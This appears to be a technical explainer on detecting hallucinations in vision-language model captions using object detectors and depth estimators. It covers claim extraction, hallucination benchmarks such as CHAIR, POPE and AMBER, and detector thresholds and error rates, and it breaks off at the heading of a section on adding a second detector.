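# Checking vision-language model outputs with object-detection and depth-estimation models

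## What is checked, and what does the checking

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text prompt and writes text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. The text may contain hallucinations, which are statements that the image contradicts or does not support. One way to find them is to run a second vision model, the checker, on the same image and compare its output with the text. The checker is usually an object detector, which identifies and locates objects, but some statements require a depth estimator, which predicts how far each part of the scene is from the camera.

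Suppose a photograph shows two people at a table, with a dog lying to the right of the table and behind a chair. A VLM writes, "Three people sit at a table with a bottle of wine, and a dog lies to the left of the table, in front of a chair." The sentence contains four false claims, where a claim is a single statement that can be checked by itself.

| Claim | In the photograph | What can test it |
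|---|---|---|
| There is a bottle | No bottle | Detector: search for "bottle" and see whether it returns a box |
| There are three people | Two people | Detector: count the boxes for "person" |
| The dog is left of the table | It is on the right | Detector: compare the horizontal positions of the two boxes |
| The dog is in front of the chair | It is behind | Depth estimator: compare the distances inside the two boxes |

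The last test needs both models because a box doesn't show how far away an object is. In *RelCheck*, Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos (2026) built a correction system that uses boxes to work out left, right, above and below. They instruct it to ignore box geometry for "in front of" and "behind", and leave adding a depth estimator to future work.

Papers usually sort hallucinations into errors about objects, attributes and relations, but they define these categories differently. Patil and colleagues classify a wrong number of objects as an attribute error and a wrong position as a relation error. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) classifies number errors as object errors and position errors as attribute errors. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats number as an attribute and limits "relation" to whether two objects touch. A reported gain on "attributes" may therefore concern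 colours in one paper and left-right position in another.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides object hallucinations differently. Intrinsic ones name something that is definitely not in the image, and extrinsic ones name something whose existence cannot be confirmed from the image, such as a key in a man's pocket. A detector returns no box in either case, so its output does not distinguish the two.

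### Why the text can depart from the image

*Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM as three modules. The first cuts the image into patches and turns them into vectors. The second maps those vectors into the space in which a language model represents words. The third is the language model, which writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the image, the prompt and the tokens already written to compute a probability for every possible next token.

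When a model describes an image, the words it has already written can influence the next word more than the image does. After "a plate of food with broccoli and a", the word "fork" is likely whatever the picture shows. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), which gives this example, compared the mistakes of captioning models with the predictions of two simpler models, one given only the image and the other only the preceding words. Captioning models that hallucinated more tended to make the mistakes that the text-only model would make. The hallucinated objects also came late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word sentence.

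Those captioners were small. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested four early VLMs on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined and labelled 80 kinds of object. On average, between 42% and 55% of the objects a model hallucinated in an image belonged to the ten most frequent kinds. That is suggestive, though common objects are also the ones that captions mention most. *RLHF-V* (2023) offers a closer test by comparing the same objects inside and outside their usual scene. The VLM LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated ten typical living-room objects at an average rate of 25.2% over the whole benchmark and 41.8% in living rooms. Across four kinds of scene, the average rise was 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 5.0 for OpenAI's GPT-4V. But Qwen-VL's rate fell by 4.1 points in bathrooms.

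Co-occurrence is one of several causes of error. The image module can also mistake one thing for another, and training can teach the error directly. *RLHF-V* points out that random cropping may cut an object out of a training picture while its name stays in the caption. A checker works the same way whatever the cause, because it only compares the finished claim with the image.

### What a detector and a depth estimator return

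A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Older detectors know a fixed set of categories, such as COCO's 80. An open-vocabulary detector accepts any noun phrase, which suits text that may mention anything. Grounding DINO is the one that both Yin and colleagues and Patil and colleagues use. The latter keep the set

{(ℓ, B, c) : c ≥ τ},

where ℓ is the label, B the box, c the confidence and τ a threshold, which they set at 0.35. For the photograph above the list might hold two people, a dog, a table and a chair, and nothing for "bottle".

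The threshold τ affects how often a detector makes two kinds of error. In a miss, it fails to find an object that is present, so a true claim looks false. In a false alarm, it reports an object that is absent, so a hallucination passes. Raising τ generally gives more misses and fewer false alarms. The list also omits a lot of information, such as whether the people are eating or arguing, which can't be inferred from their boxes.

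A monocular depth estimator takes a single image and returns one depth value per pixel. Relative depth values give only the order or proportion of distances, which is enough to check a claim such as "the dog is in front of the chair". Checking "the dog is two metres away" requires metric depth, which is measured in metres. The depth map has no labels, so a program has to use the object detector's boxes to find the pixels for the dog and the chair before it can compare their depths.

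### The case for an outside checker

The detector has a narrower task than the VLM: it is trained to locate objects and does not have to continue a partly written sentence. Its output is also easy to inspect, because anyone can draw a box labeled "dog" on the image and see whether there is a dog in it. Yin and colleagues' system adds box coordinates to the corrected text so that readers can make this check.

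The remaining argument is that a detector's errors may differ from the VLM's. Patil and colleagues rely on it when they describe outside evidence as independent of the associations that the VLM has learned, and when they warn that a VLM asked to criticise its own answer probably has the same weakness as before. But they are assuming that the errors differ. A detector has also learned from photographs in which forks lie beside plates, and an open-vocabulary detector takes in language as well as pixels. If the VLM reports a fork that is not there and the detector draws a box around it, their agreement is not evidence that the caption is right. The value of the check depends on how often the detector is wrong on the particular claims that the VLM gets wrong, and high average accuracy does not show that this is rare.

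A detector can also aid a VLM by supplying detections before it answers, instead of checking the answer afterward. An early example of aiding is Neural Baby Talk, a captioner in Rohrbach and colleagues' comparison that builds its sentence around detected objects. It hallucinated in 7.4% of its captions, the lowest rate among the models compared, while the highest was 17.7%. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that it may have benefited from a detector trained on COCO, the dataset used in the test. It could still describe a woman sitting on a bench that was not there, because its captions were not checked after they were written.

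Checking produces a verdict on each claim, and researchers can score those verdicts separately from the VLM's answers. Its drawback is that it happens after the VLM has written its answer, when one error may already have led to others. Rohrbach and colleagues reran one captioner while blocking the words for absent objects. The words that came after the point where the original caption had named such an object changed 47.3% of the time. In some captions one hallucination had led to another, such as a "cat" to a "chair", and deleting "cat" from the finished caption would leave "chair" in place.

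### From human annotations to a detector

Rohrbach and colleagues also gave the field its first standard measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). CHAIR converts each word of a caption to the singular, maps synonyms to the 80 COCO objects ("player" becomes "person"), and looks up whether each object is in the image. The reference combines the objects that annotators outlined in the image with those mentioned in captions that people wrote for it. Using either source alone made the measured hallucination rate too high, because annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and people writing captions skip much of what is in view.

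CHAIR has two forms:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = sentences with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

Lower scores are better for both CHAIRi and CHAIRs. The caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, but the image has no bench. One of its three objects is therefore hallucinated, which gives a CHAIRi of 0.33 and a CHAIRs of 1. Later work on longer outputs calculates CHAIRs over whole captions instead of sentences.

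The method works only on images that people have already annotated, and only for objects on a fixed list, as *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) notes. In 2023, Li and colleagues tried to remove the need for human annotation. They built the same yes/no test twice on COCO images, once from the human annotations and once from the output of SEEM, a model that divides an image into labelled regions. The three VLMs they tested ranked the same both times, but their scores changed. On the hardest setting, MiniGPT-4 scored 71.4 with the human annotations and 62.7 with SEEM's output. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to SEEM's finer labels, which make the questions harder. SEEM's mistakes could also lower scores, because a VLM that correctly reports a chair loses the point if SEEM missed it. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

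Later that year, Yin and colleagues generated the automatic reference for each answer rather than for a benchmark, using Grounding DINO to look for the objects the VLM had just named. This works on any photograph, but the reference may now be wrong, and its errors enter every later step.

### The measures

For a question such as "is there a dog?", precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of objects present that receive a "yes". F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). A detector's false alarms lower its precision, and its misses lower its recall.

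**CHAIR** remains in use, but its scores depend heavily on how much the model writes. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, an early open VLM, for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The average length rose from 64 to 91 words, and CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. CHAIR values are therefore comparable only under the same prompt and length limit, such as the request in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) for a detailed description of at most 512 tokens. A model can also improve its score by mentioning fewer objects, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions.

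**POPE** (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) is Li and colleagues' set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image. Half the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen differently in each of three settings: random objects, popular objects that are frequent in the dataset, and adversarial objects that often occur with what is in the picture. The full version described in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) has 27,000 questions on images from three datasets. Many papers use far fewer questions. For example, Yin and colleagues used 50 images, and Patil and colleagues used 500 questions per setting.

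A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7 on POPE without looking at the image, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. This weakens one argument for the test, that its scores are stable when the question is reworded. Li and colleagues found that four wordings changed LLaVA's F1 very little (a standard deviation of 0.78, against 3.22 for CHAIRi). But LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time in their main tests, so its F1 had little room to vary, and it stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 across the four wordings.

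**The MME hallucination subset** consists of four subtasks from the *MME* benchmark (2023), which *Generate, but Verify* (2025) lists as existence, count, position and colour. Each subtask has 30 images with two yes/no questions per image. The score adds accuracy to "accuracy+", the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, for a maximum of 200 per subtask and 800 in all. In Patil and colleagues' run, LLaVA scored 50 on position because it answered half the questions correctly but never both for the same image. The subset is so small that one more correct answer adds five points if it completes a pair, so a ten-point difference can come from two questions.

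**Object HalBench** applies the idea of CHAIR to detailed descriptions of COCO images. *RLHF-V* uses eight different prompts with it to make the results more stable. The benchmark reports the percentage of descriptions that contain any hallucinated object (the response-level rate) and the percentage of object mentions that are hallucinated (the mention-level rate). LLaVA-1.5 scored 46.3% and 22.6% respectively, and GPT-4V scored 13.6% and 7.3%.

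**AMBER** has 1,004 images of its own, with annotations for 337 kinds of object. For free descriptions, it reports CHAIR and three other measures: the share of descriptions with a hallucination (Hal), the share of annotated objects mentioned (Cover), and the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of objects annotators expected models to imagine (Cog). Its yes/no questions cover existence, attributes and contact. Wang and colleagues compute precision and recall on the questions whose correct answer is "no", so recall means nearly the opposite of what it means in POPE. The VLM mPLUG-Owl answers "yes" to almost everything, and its recall is above 99% on POPE but 10.5% on AMBER.

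None of these measures tests depth order. CHAIR, POPE and Object HalBench test only whether objects are present. MME's position questions are about left and right, according to Patil and colleagues, and AMBER's relation questions are about contact between objects. A depth estimator could correct every "in front of" error in a model's captions without changing any of these scores.

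## Turning generated text into claims that can be checked

An open-vocabulary detector takes a short phrase, and a depth estimator takes only an image, so neither can check a paragraph directly. A program first has to split the text into sentences, identify the objects, attributes and relations in each, and write a query for every claim. A mistake in any of these steps can make the result wrong even if the detector is perfect, because the detector will receive the wrong query.

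Suppose a VLM writes: "Two women sit on a bench to the right of a brown dog. It is lying in front of a bicycle with a flat tyre. The park has a peaceful atmosphere and grass for children to play on."

| Claim | Type | Detector query | Required checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are two women | Count | "woman" | Detector |
| There is a bench | Object | "bench" | Detector |
| The women are sitting on the bench | Relation | "woman", "bench" | Another VLM |
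| There is a dog | Object | "dog" | Detector |
| The dog is brown | Attribute | "dog" | Another VLM, shown the box |
| The bench is right of the dog | Position | "bench", "dog" | Detector |
| The dog is lying down | Attribute | "dog" | Another VLM, shown the box |
| There is a bicycle | Object | "bicycle" | Detector |
| The dog is in front of the bicycle | Depth order | "dog", "bicycle" | Detector and depth estimator |
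| The bicycle has a flat tyre | Part and attribute | "bicycle", then "tyre" inside its box | Detector for the tyre, another VLM for "flat" |
| The place is a park | Scene | None | Another VLM |
| The atmosphere is peaceful | Interpretation | None | None |
| There is grass | Object | "grass" | Detector |
| (children) | No claim | None | None |

A detector alone can settle six of the thirteen claims, and a depth estimator adds a seventh. The last row is there because a program that collects only nouns would send "child" to the detector, find no child and report a hallucination, even though the caption doesn't describe a child in the park.

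### Parsers and language models

A scene-graph parser, a program that converts a sentence into triples, can fill in such a table. *FACTUAL* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) uses two forms of triple, (object, has_attribute, attribute) and (subject, predicate, object). The first sentence above gives (women, sit on, bench), (bench, to the right of, dog) and (dog, has_attribute, brown). These triples suit checking well because the nouns become detector queries and the predicate determines which checker to use.

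Early parsers relied on grammar. The one in *SPICE* (2016), a method for scoring captions, identifies the grammatical dependencies between words, adjusts for quantities, pronouns and plurals, and then applies nine rules to extract objects, attributes and relations. An added rule treats every noun as an object, even one like "atmosphere". Relying on grammar also leads these parsers to misinterpret meaning. Li, Chai and colleagues found that the parsers interpret "without leaves" as meaning that leaves are in the scene. To correct such errors, they re-annotated 40,369 captions and trained a language model on them.

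Those captions average six words, but a VLM may write a hundred or more. For *DiscoSG*, Lin, Teng and colleagues (2025) had experts annotate 400 captions averaging 181 words, and tested parsers on 100 of them. The score below is the F1 between a parser's triples and the experts', counting only exact matches. The last column gives the share of captions in which GPT-4o judged that the parser had failed to link mentions of the same thing across sentences.

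| Method | Score | Seconds per caption | Captions with a linking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based parser used in SPICE | 17.0 | 0.21 | – |
| FACTUAL parser, sentence by sentence | 49.4 | 0.19 | 61% |
| GPT-4o, prompted with three examples | 53.2 | 19.8 | 36% |
| DiscoSG-Refiner-large, which edits the FACTUAL output | 66.2 | 0.71 | 43% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 300 expert graphs | 73.1 | 36.9 | 28% |

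Prompting GPT-4o gained only 3.8 points over the FACTUAL parser and took about a hundred times as long, but it was much better at linking mentions. This matters for the "it" in the example, because a parser given only the second sentence cannot identify "it" as a dog. The sentence-by-sentence method also merges objects with the same name, so two different dogs in two sentences become one. Fine-tuned GPT-4o did best, but it may have had an advantage because 298 of the 400 expert graphs began as drafts from earlier fine-tuned versions of it.

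A better graph does not guarantee much better detection of hallucinations. Lin and colleagues also built 200 pairs of captions, one hallucinated and one corrected, and tested whether various metrics scored the corrected caption higher against a reference caption. Replacing the FACTUAL graphs with those from DiscoSG-Refiner-large left SPICE's accuracy at 86.5% and raised that of a softer version of SPICE from 88.0% to 89.0%. The largest gain, from 69.5% to 74.0%, was for CAPTURE, another metric that compares graphs.

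The accuracy of a check also depends on how the program uses the triples. CAPTURE runs the FACTUAL parser on short pieces of text and merges the results, because the parser performs worse on detailed descriptions, as *Blind Spot Navigation* (2025) explains. But *SC-Captioner* (2025) points out that CAPTURE matches attributes without checking which objects they belong to. If a caption calls a white dog brown, "brown" could still count as correct because the bench is brown.

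The choice between triples and free text is separate from the choice of tool. *Harnessing Caption Detailness for Data-Efficient Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) prompts a language model, Llama3-70B, to produce the scene graph. SENTINEL, which builds preference pairs from detector results, uses a parser. Yin and colleagues' *Woodpecker* has a language model write questions about the objects it has extracted.

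### FaithScore and ALOHa

Two earlier metrics established the use of prompted language models to extract claims. *FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) first has ChatGPT split an answer at the punctuation and label each piece as descriptive or analytical. In "The image features a white bird, which is likely a swan", the second piece is analytical, so FaithScore doesn't check whether the bird is a swan. ChatGPT then breaks the descriptive pieces into atomic facts, single statements about an entity, relation, colour, count or other attribute. "A red velvet couch with a cat lying on it" yields five: there is a couch, there is a cat, the cat is lying on the couch, the couch is red, and the couch is velvet. A second VLM judges each fact against the image, and the score is the share of facts it accepts.

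Extracting atomic facts gives far more to check than listing objects does. Human annotators counted 11.3 atomic facts in the average answer, while CHAIR found 2.4 objects. ChatGPT's extraction was fairly accurate. It labelled 90.7% of 1,382 pieces correctly, and in a sample of 100 answers only 2% of its atomic facts were made up. Even so, extraction errors noticeably affected the final score. With the best verifier, FaithScore's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58 when Jing and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's facts with the annotators'. With the weakest of the three verifiers compared, the same change raised the correlation only from 0.319 to 0.323. Extraction errors may therefore matter more as verifiers improve.

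In *ALOHa*, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to extract only the objects from captions. It had to keep adjectives, avoid repeats, leave out things with no visual presence such as sound or emotion, add "(possibly)" where the caption was uncertain, list alternatives with "or", and put every noun in the singular. ChatGPT returned 98.6% of the objects in the captions, and 3.0% of what it returned was not in them. Putting nouns in the singular turns "two women" into "woman", so the count can no longer be checked.

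ALOHa then compares the extracted phrases with phrases from human reference captions and with the output of a detector trained on COCO. A text-embedding model scores the similarity of each pair, so if the image shows a dog, "wolf" is penalized less than "potato". Petryk and colleagues tested ALOHa on 400 captions labelled by experts. Among the captions with a hallucination, ALOHa's lowest-scoring object was a real hallucination 20.3% of the time, while CHAIR identified one 6.7% of the time. Without the detector, ALOHa's figure was 19.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from better extraction and matching against human captions. CHAIR did better on objects covered by its fixed list. When hallucinations were created by swapping COCO objects for similar ones, CHAIR located 79.0% of them and ALOHa located 40.0%. On a similar test with objects beyond COCO, CHAIR located 14.4% and ALOHa located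 45.2%.

Later work has moved some of this extraction into the VLM. *Generate, but Verify* trains the VLM to put a marker before each checkable phrase and a second marker after it to record whether the phrase is well supported. This removes the separate extraction step, but any phrase the VLM fails to mark is not checked.

### Words that make poor queries

Even a correctly extracted noun can be a poor query. A detector with fixed categories needs a list of synonyms, and broad lists cause errors. In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) left "table", "seat" and "container" out of their list because these words often refer to something other than the COCO category. They also dropped "orange" because GPT-4o often mistook the colour for the fruit. An open-vocabulary detector needs no such list, but it cannot correct an extraction that turns "hot dog" into "dog".

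To check a claim about part of an object, such as a bicycle's tyre, the program has to find the bicycle first and then look for the tyre inside its bounding box. COCO has no category for tyres, and replacing "tyre" with "bicycle" would test only whether there is a bicycle. Searching the whole image for "tyre" might find one on a parked car instead.

Abstract nouns such as "atmosphere" should produce no query. Prompts like ALOHa's exclude some of them, and CAPTURE filters its output with a list of stop words, but some nouns are abstract only in context. In "the picture depicts a car", the text alone is not enough to tell whether "picture" means the image or a picture hanging in the scene. Li, Chai and colleagues let their annotators look at the image to decide. An automatic extractor given the image might correct a false claim without flagging it, before the claim is checked.

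The safest way to handle plurals is to query the singular and store the number separately. The text may not give a number. For example, "three men reading books" could describe two books or three. For mass nouns such as "grass", a detector can test presence, but the number of boxes it returns is meaningless.

A phrase can also be too specific. If a detector finds nothing for "purple shirt", the shirt could be missing or it could be white. ALOHa handles this in text by adding the bare noun to the reference phrases, so that "shirt" matches "white shirt" but "purple shirt" does not match fully. A detector pipeline can get a similar result by querying "shirt" and then testing the colour.

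### When a mention is not a claim

The example caption's mention of children is what Hsu and colleagues call non-assertive, because it names an object without claiming that the object is in the image. They label each mention by its usage, which depends only on the text, and by whether the object is in the image. A mention is concrete if the caption correctly claims that the object is present, hallucinated if it claims this incorrectly, and non-assertive if it makes no such claim, whether or not the object is present.

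For each of four subtypes of non-assertive mentions, the table gives the share that two metrics count as hallucinations, across five VLMs. THRONE, the second metric, uses language models to judge whether a caption implies that an object is present.

| Subtype | Example | CHAIR | THRONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "possibly a remote control" | 49–59% | 55–62% |
| Depictive | "a painting of a ship" | 36–52% | 58–66% |
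| Purpose | "a bench for people to sit on" | 34–38% | 29–62% |
| Negation | "no cars are visible" | 30–68% | 0–14% |

The labelling prompt treats hypothetical mentions, such as "large enough to fit a truck", as non-assertive, but they have no subtype of their own and enter the data only if they fit one of the four subtypes. Hsu and colleagues exclude general statements such as "a road where cars usually drive".

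Their dataset, NAME-Bench, has 25,497 mentions of COCO objects, of which 7,197 are non-assertive. The mentions come from captions that LLaVA-1.5 and four newer VLMs wrote for COCO images. GPT-4o labelled each mention's usage from the text alone, and COCO's annotations showed whether the object was in the image. When two people relabelled 250 mentions, they agreed with GPT-4o on usage 90.9% of the time. Agreement on the subtype was lowest for hedges, at 82.6%.

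Non-assertive mentions are rare in ordinary captions, making up 1.3% of object mentions for LLaVA-1.5 and 4.2–5.0% for the newer models. Because the newer models hallucinate much less, these mentions make up a larger share of the hallucinations CHAIR reports for them. Out of 1,000 object mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 are non-assertive, and CHAIR counts 25 of those as hallucinations. About 63 of the other 950 are real hallucinations, but CHAIR counts only 43 of them, partly because it also accepts objects named in human reference captions. So 25 of the 68 hallucinations it reports, or 37%, are not hallucinations. This share is 28–37% across the four newer models and about 2% for LLaVA-1.5.

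Hsu and colleagues also tested twelve hallucination detectors, none of which was an object detector. Most used signals inside the VLM, such as its attention to the image. At thresholds that flagged 10% of concrete mentions, the trained detectors flagged 56% of non-assertive mentions on average, and the untrained ones flagged 31%.

Adding about 100 non-assertive examples to the training data largely fixed this for LLaVA-1.5. The share of non-assertive mentions that five trained programs flagged fell from 18–52% to 4–6%, with little drop in detection of real hallucinations. For the newer models, reaching 5–10% took five to ten times as many examples and reduced detection more. One program's detection of real hallucinations on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 64% to 51%. A filter that used only the text caught 62–69% of non-assertive mentions, but on the newer models it also removed 2–4% of real hallucinations.

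These corrections do not carry over directly to a pipeline built on an object detector. The problem arises in the pipeline's extraction step, and if a language model already does the extraction, the same prompt could ask how the caption uses each object. The pipeline should not discard every mention that doesn't assert an object's presence. "No cars are visible" claims an absence, which a detector can test by searching for a car, although NAME-Bench does not treat the sentence as a hallucination even when a car is there. A painted ship also needs care, because a detector may draw a box around the painting and appear to confirm that there is a real ship.

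Hedges are the hardest to classify. ALOHa ignores objects marked "possibly", and Hsu and colleagues count hedges as non-assertive, which they acknowledge is a convention. Treating hedges as claims did not remove the false alarms on the other three subtypes. Hsu and colleagues warn that a model could improve its CHAIR score by hedging less. A checker that skips hedges creates the opposite incentive, because a model could avoid being checked by putting "possibly" before every doubtful object. Checking hedged objects and reporting them separately would avoid both problems.

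## Checking whether a mentioned object is in the image

Once a program has a noun to look for, such as "bench", it can send the noun to the detector and check whether any box scores above a threshold set by the user. The threshold is necessary because Grounding DINO produces 900 boxes for every query, even when the object isn't in the image.

### How the detector matches a phrase to a region

In *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), one network turns the image into a set of vectors, usually more than 10,000, each describing a small region. Another turns the query into one vector per token. The two sets then pass through six layers that update each set using the other, so the image vectors reflect the query before the model draws any box.

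Next, the model chooses where to look. It compares each image vector xᵢ with each text vector tⱼ and keeps the 900 positions with the highest value of

maxⱼ (xᵢ · tⱼ).

For the query "dog", the model keeps the 900 image positions that most resemble "dog". It ranks positions relative to each other, so it keeps 900 even if the picture contains no dog. Six more layers turn these positions into boxes, and the model compares each box with the query's tokens again to give it a similarity score for every word.

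One query can contain several nouns, such as "dog. bench. bicycle." Liu and colleagues block the connections between unrelated category names so that "dog" does not change the vector for "bench".

According to the README on Hugging Face, the detector keeps a box if its highest score for any word is above the box threshold, then labels the box with the words that score above the text threshold. Suppose the query is "brown dog", the dog in the image is black, and its box scores 0.50 for "dog" and 0.15 for "brown". With a box threshold of 0.35 and a text threshold of 0.25, the detector returns the box with the label "dog". A program that only checks whether the detector returned a box would wrongly accept "brown dog".

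Long queries make false detections more likely. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) reports that open-vocabulary detectors match single words in a query and often draw false boxes for them. Counting the boxes returned for a full product description, without checking what each one matched, would therefore fail. It is safer to query a short noun phrase and accept only boxes that match the noun.

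### Moving the threshold

The scores below are illustrative. They show the best box for each of six nouns in one kitchen photograph.

| Noun | In the image? | Best score | Result at 0.20 | Result at 0.35 | Result at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Yes | 0.71 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Chair | Yes | 0.44 | Correct | Correct | Miss |
| Fork, half hidden | Yes | 0.28 | Correct | Miss | Miss |
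| Cat (really a cushion) | No | 0.39 | False alarm | False alarm | Correct |
| Knife | No | 0.24 | False alarm | Correct | Correct |
| Bottle | No | 0.12 | Correct | Correct | Correct |

No threshold gets all six right, because the cushion scores higher as a cat than the hidden fork does as a fork. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in *VIRO* when they varied Grounding DINO's threshold. They chose 0.2 because later steps in their system filter out some of the false boxes.

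Sources use different thresholds for Grounding DINO. Patil and colleagues used 0.35, an example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* uses 0.4 for boxes and 0.3 for text, and Roboflow's *Grounding DINO* page gives a default of 0.5 for both. The statement "Grounding DINO found no fork" therefore means little without the threshold.

### What to conclude from an empty result

If no box passes the threshold, one option is for the program to conclude that the object is absent. Park and colleagues' system does this, ending the search with the answer "no target" if any step returns an empty result. But if the detector has missed an object that is in the image, the program will wrongly treat the mention of it as an error, and a correction system may delete a true statement.

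The program can also record the verdict as uncertain, which makes sense if the best score was just below the threshold or a second detector did find the object. SENTINEL, for example, labels an object hallucinated only if two detectors both fail to find it. Uncertain claims stay unchanged unless another check settles them, so some hallucinations remain.

Lastly, the program can treat the empty result as uninformative and skip the claim. This suits categories that the detector is known to miss. Skipped claims stay in the text unverified, so a fair report of the checker's accuracy also gives the share of claims that it accepted or rejected.

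### How many accusations are right

In a hypothetical example, a VLM mentions 1,000 objects, of which 200 are hallucinated. The detector finds 90% of the objects that are present and wrongly detects 15% of those that are absent.

| | Detector finds it | Detector finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Hallucinated | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

If the program treats an object as absent whenever the detector finds nothing, it flags 250 mentions, of which 170 (68%) are hallucinated. The other 80 refer to objects that are in the image. The program is wrong much less often when it accepts a mention, since only 30 of the 750 it accepts (4%) are hallucinated.

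The 68% figure depends on how often the VLM hallucinates. In the captions that Hsu and colleagues studied, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated about 63 of 950 asserted objects. The same detector would flag about 54 of those 63, along with 89 of the 887 real objects, so only 38% of the flagged objects would be hallucinations. A checker that improves an older VLM's captions can therefore make a better VLM's captions worse, even if the checker is just as accurate.

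### Measured false alarms

Park and colleagues tested open-vocabulary detectors on gRefCOCO, which includes "no-target" descriptions of things that are not in the image. Grounding DINO's small version correctly rejected 22.8% of these descriptions in the split about people and 16.0% in the split about other objects. GLIP-L rejected 21.7% and 18.2%.

These rates are probably too pessimistic for a query like "fork", because the descriptions tested resemble "a middle guy in red". The image may well contain a man in blue, and detectors tend to accept him because he matches some of the words. When Park and colleagues split each description into steps that first look for the object named by the noun and then test its properties and position, correct rejections in the people split rose from 22.8% to 38.9%. The system also located more of the targets that were present, 74.6% compared with 57.1%.

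They then checked each box with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The program crops the image to the box and tests whether the box's label matches the crop better than each of a series of common categories. If "elephant" wins only about half of these comparisons, the crop is little evidence of an elephant. With a threshold adapted to each label, this check and a smaller test of spatial logic raised correct rejections to 50.2%, but the share of targets located fell to 71.9%.

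In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) used short noun phrases, which are closer to what a caption checker sends. Their benchmark includes many "hard negatives", phrases for absent objects that a model could easily mistake for something in the image. Its main score multiplies a measure of how well a model outlines the objects that are present by the correlation between its yes/no predictions of presence and the truth. On COCO, Grounding DINO's small version had an average precision (AP) of 45.7, not far behind the 56.4 of Meta's SAM 3 model. On the new benchmark, Grounding DINO scored 3.4 for boxes, SAM 3 scored 55.7, and people scored 74.0.

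Part of that gap may come from the scoring rule, which ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.5, while Grounding DINO's users often set a lower threshold. But SAM 3 also has a separate output that estimates whether the phrase is in the image, and it multiplies every box's score by that estimate. Adding this output raised the correlation for presence from 0.77 to 0.82. In a separate experiment, training with 30 hard negatives per image raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.68 and left the score for locating objects almost unchanged (62.4 to 62.8). A detector that locates objects well can therefore still be poor at recognizing when an object is absent, which is the ability a hallucination checker needs most.

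A higher threshold does not remove all false alarms. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) shows that detectors, including a Grounding DINO trained on COCO, give relatively high scores to background objects outside their categories. Look-alikes can also cause false alarms. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) gives the example of dogs and muffins, which a text query may not distinguish. In *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024), Grounding DINO's confident boxes for absent targets tended to cover large parts of the image. Discarding very large boxes would remove many of these, but it would also remove the correct box for a dog that fills the frame.

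A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading, because a detector that rarely finds anything will reliably reject absent objects. On RoboRefIt, a set of instructions for finding objects, *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) found that Grounding DINO and LLMDet did better when the target was absent than when it was present.

### Measured misses

Rare objects are harder to detect. On LVIS, a dataset with more than 1,000 categories, the large version of Grounding DINO had an average precision (AP) of 38.8 for frequent categories, 30.7 for common ones and 22.2 for rare ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's architecture causes this weakness. AP also falls when the model misplaces boxes or adds false ones, so these figures show that detection is worse for rare categories but cannot be converted into miss rates.

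*Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) comes closer to measuring a miss rate. It uses GroundingME, a benchmark of high-resolution images in which people corrected Grounding DINO's boxes for 654 objects and drew boxes for another 150 by hand. Detector proposals covered 85% of the first group and 56% of the second. The hand-drawn group may contain harder objects, and a box that overlapped the object too loosely counted as a miss even though it would be good enough for a presence check. Still, the difference suggests that if annotators build a test set from a detector's output, the objects it overlooks may be under-represented, which would make detectors look better than they are.

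Misses are also concentrated in certain object categories. *DASH* (2025), a method for finding images that make VLMs name absent objects, uses the detector OWLv2 to confirm that the objects are absent. A manual check of ten images per object found no errors for most objects, and a few categories accounted for most of the errors. OWLv2 missed pots and faucets that were clearly visible. It also did not count vans and trucks as cars, which is more a difference in definition than a missed detection. A program could treat an empty result for "faucet" as uncertain while trusting one for "dog".

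Whether a detector finds an object also depends on where the object is in the image. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes an experiment with generated objects inserted at random places on roads. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in some parts of the image, while in other parts it never missed an object.

The evidence is weaker for small and partly hidden objects. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists both as weaknesses of its checker but gives no miss rates.

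### Adding a second detector

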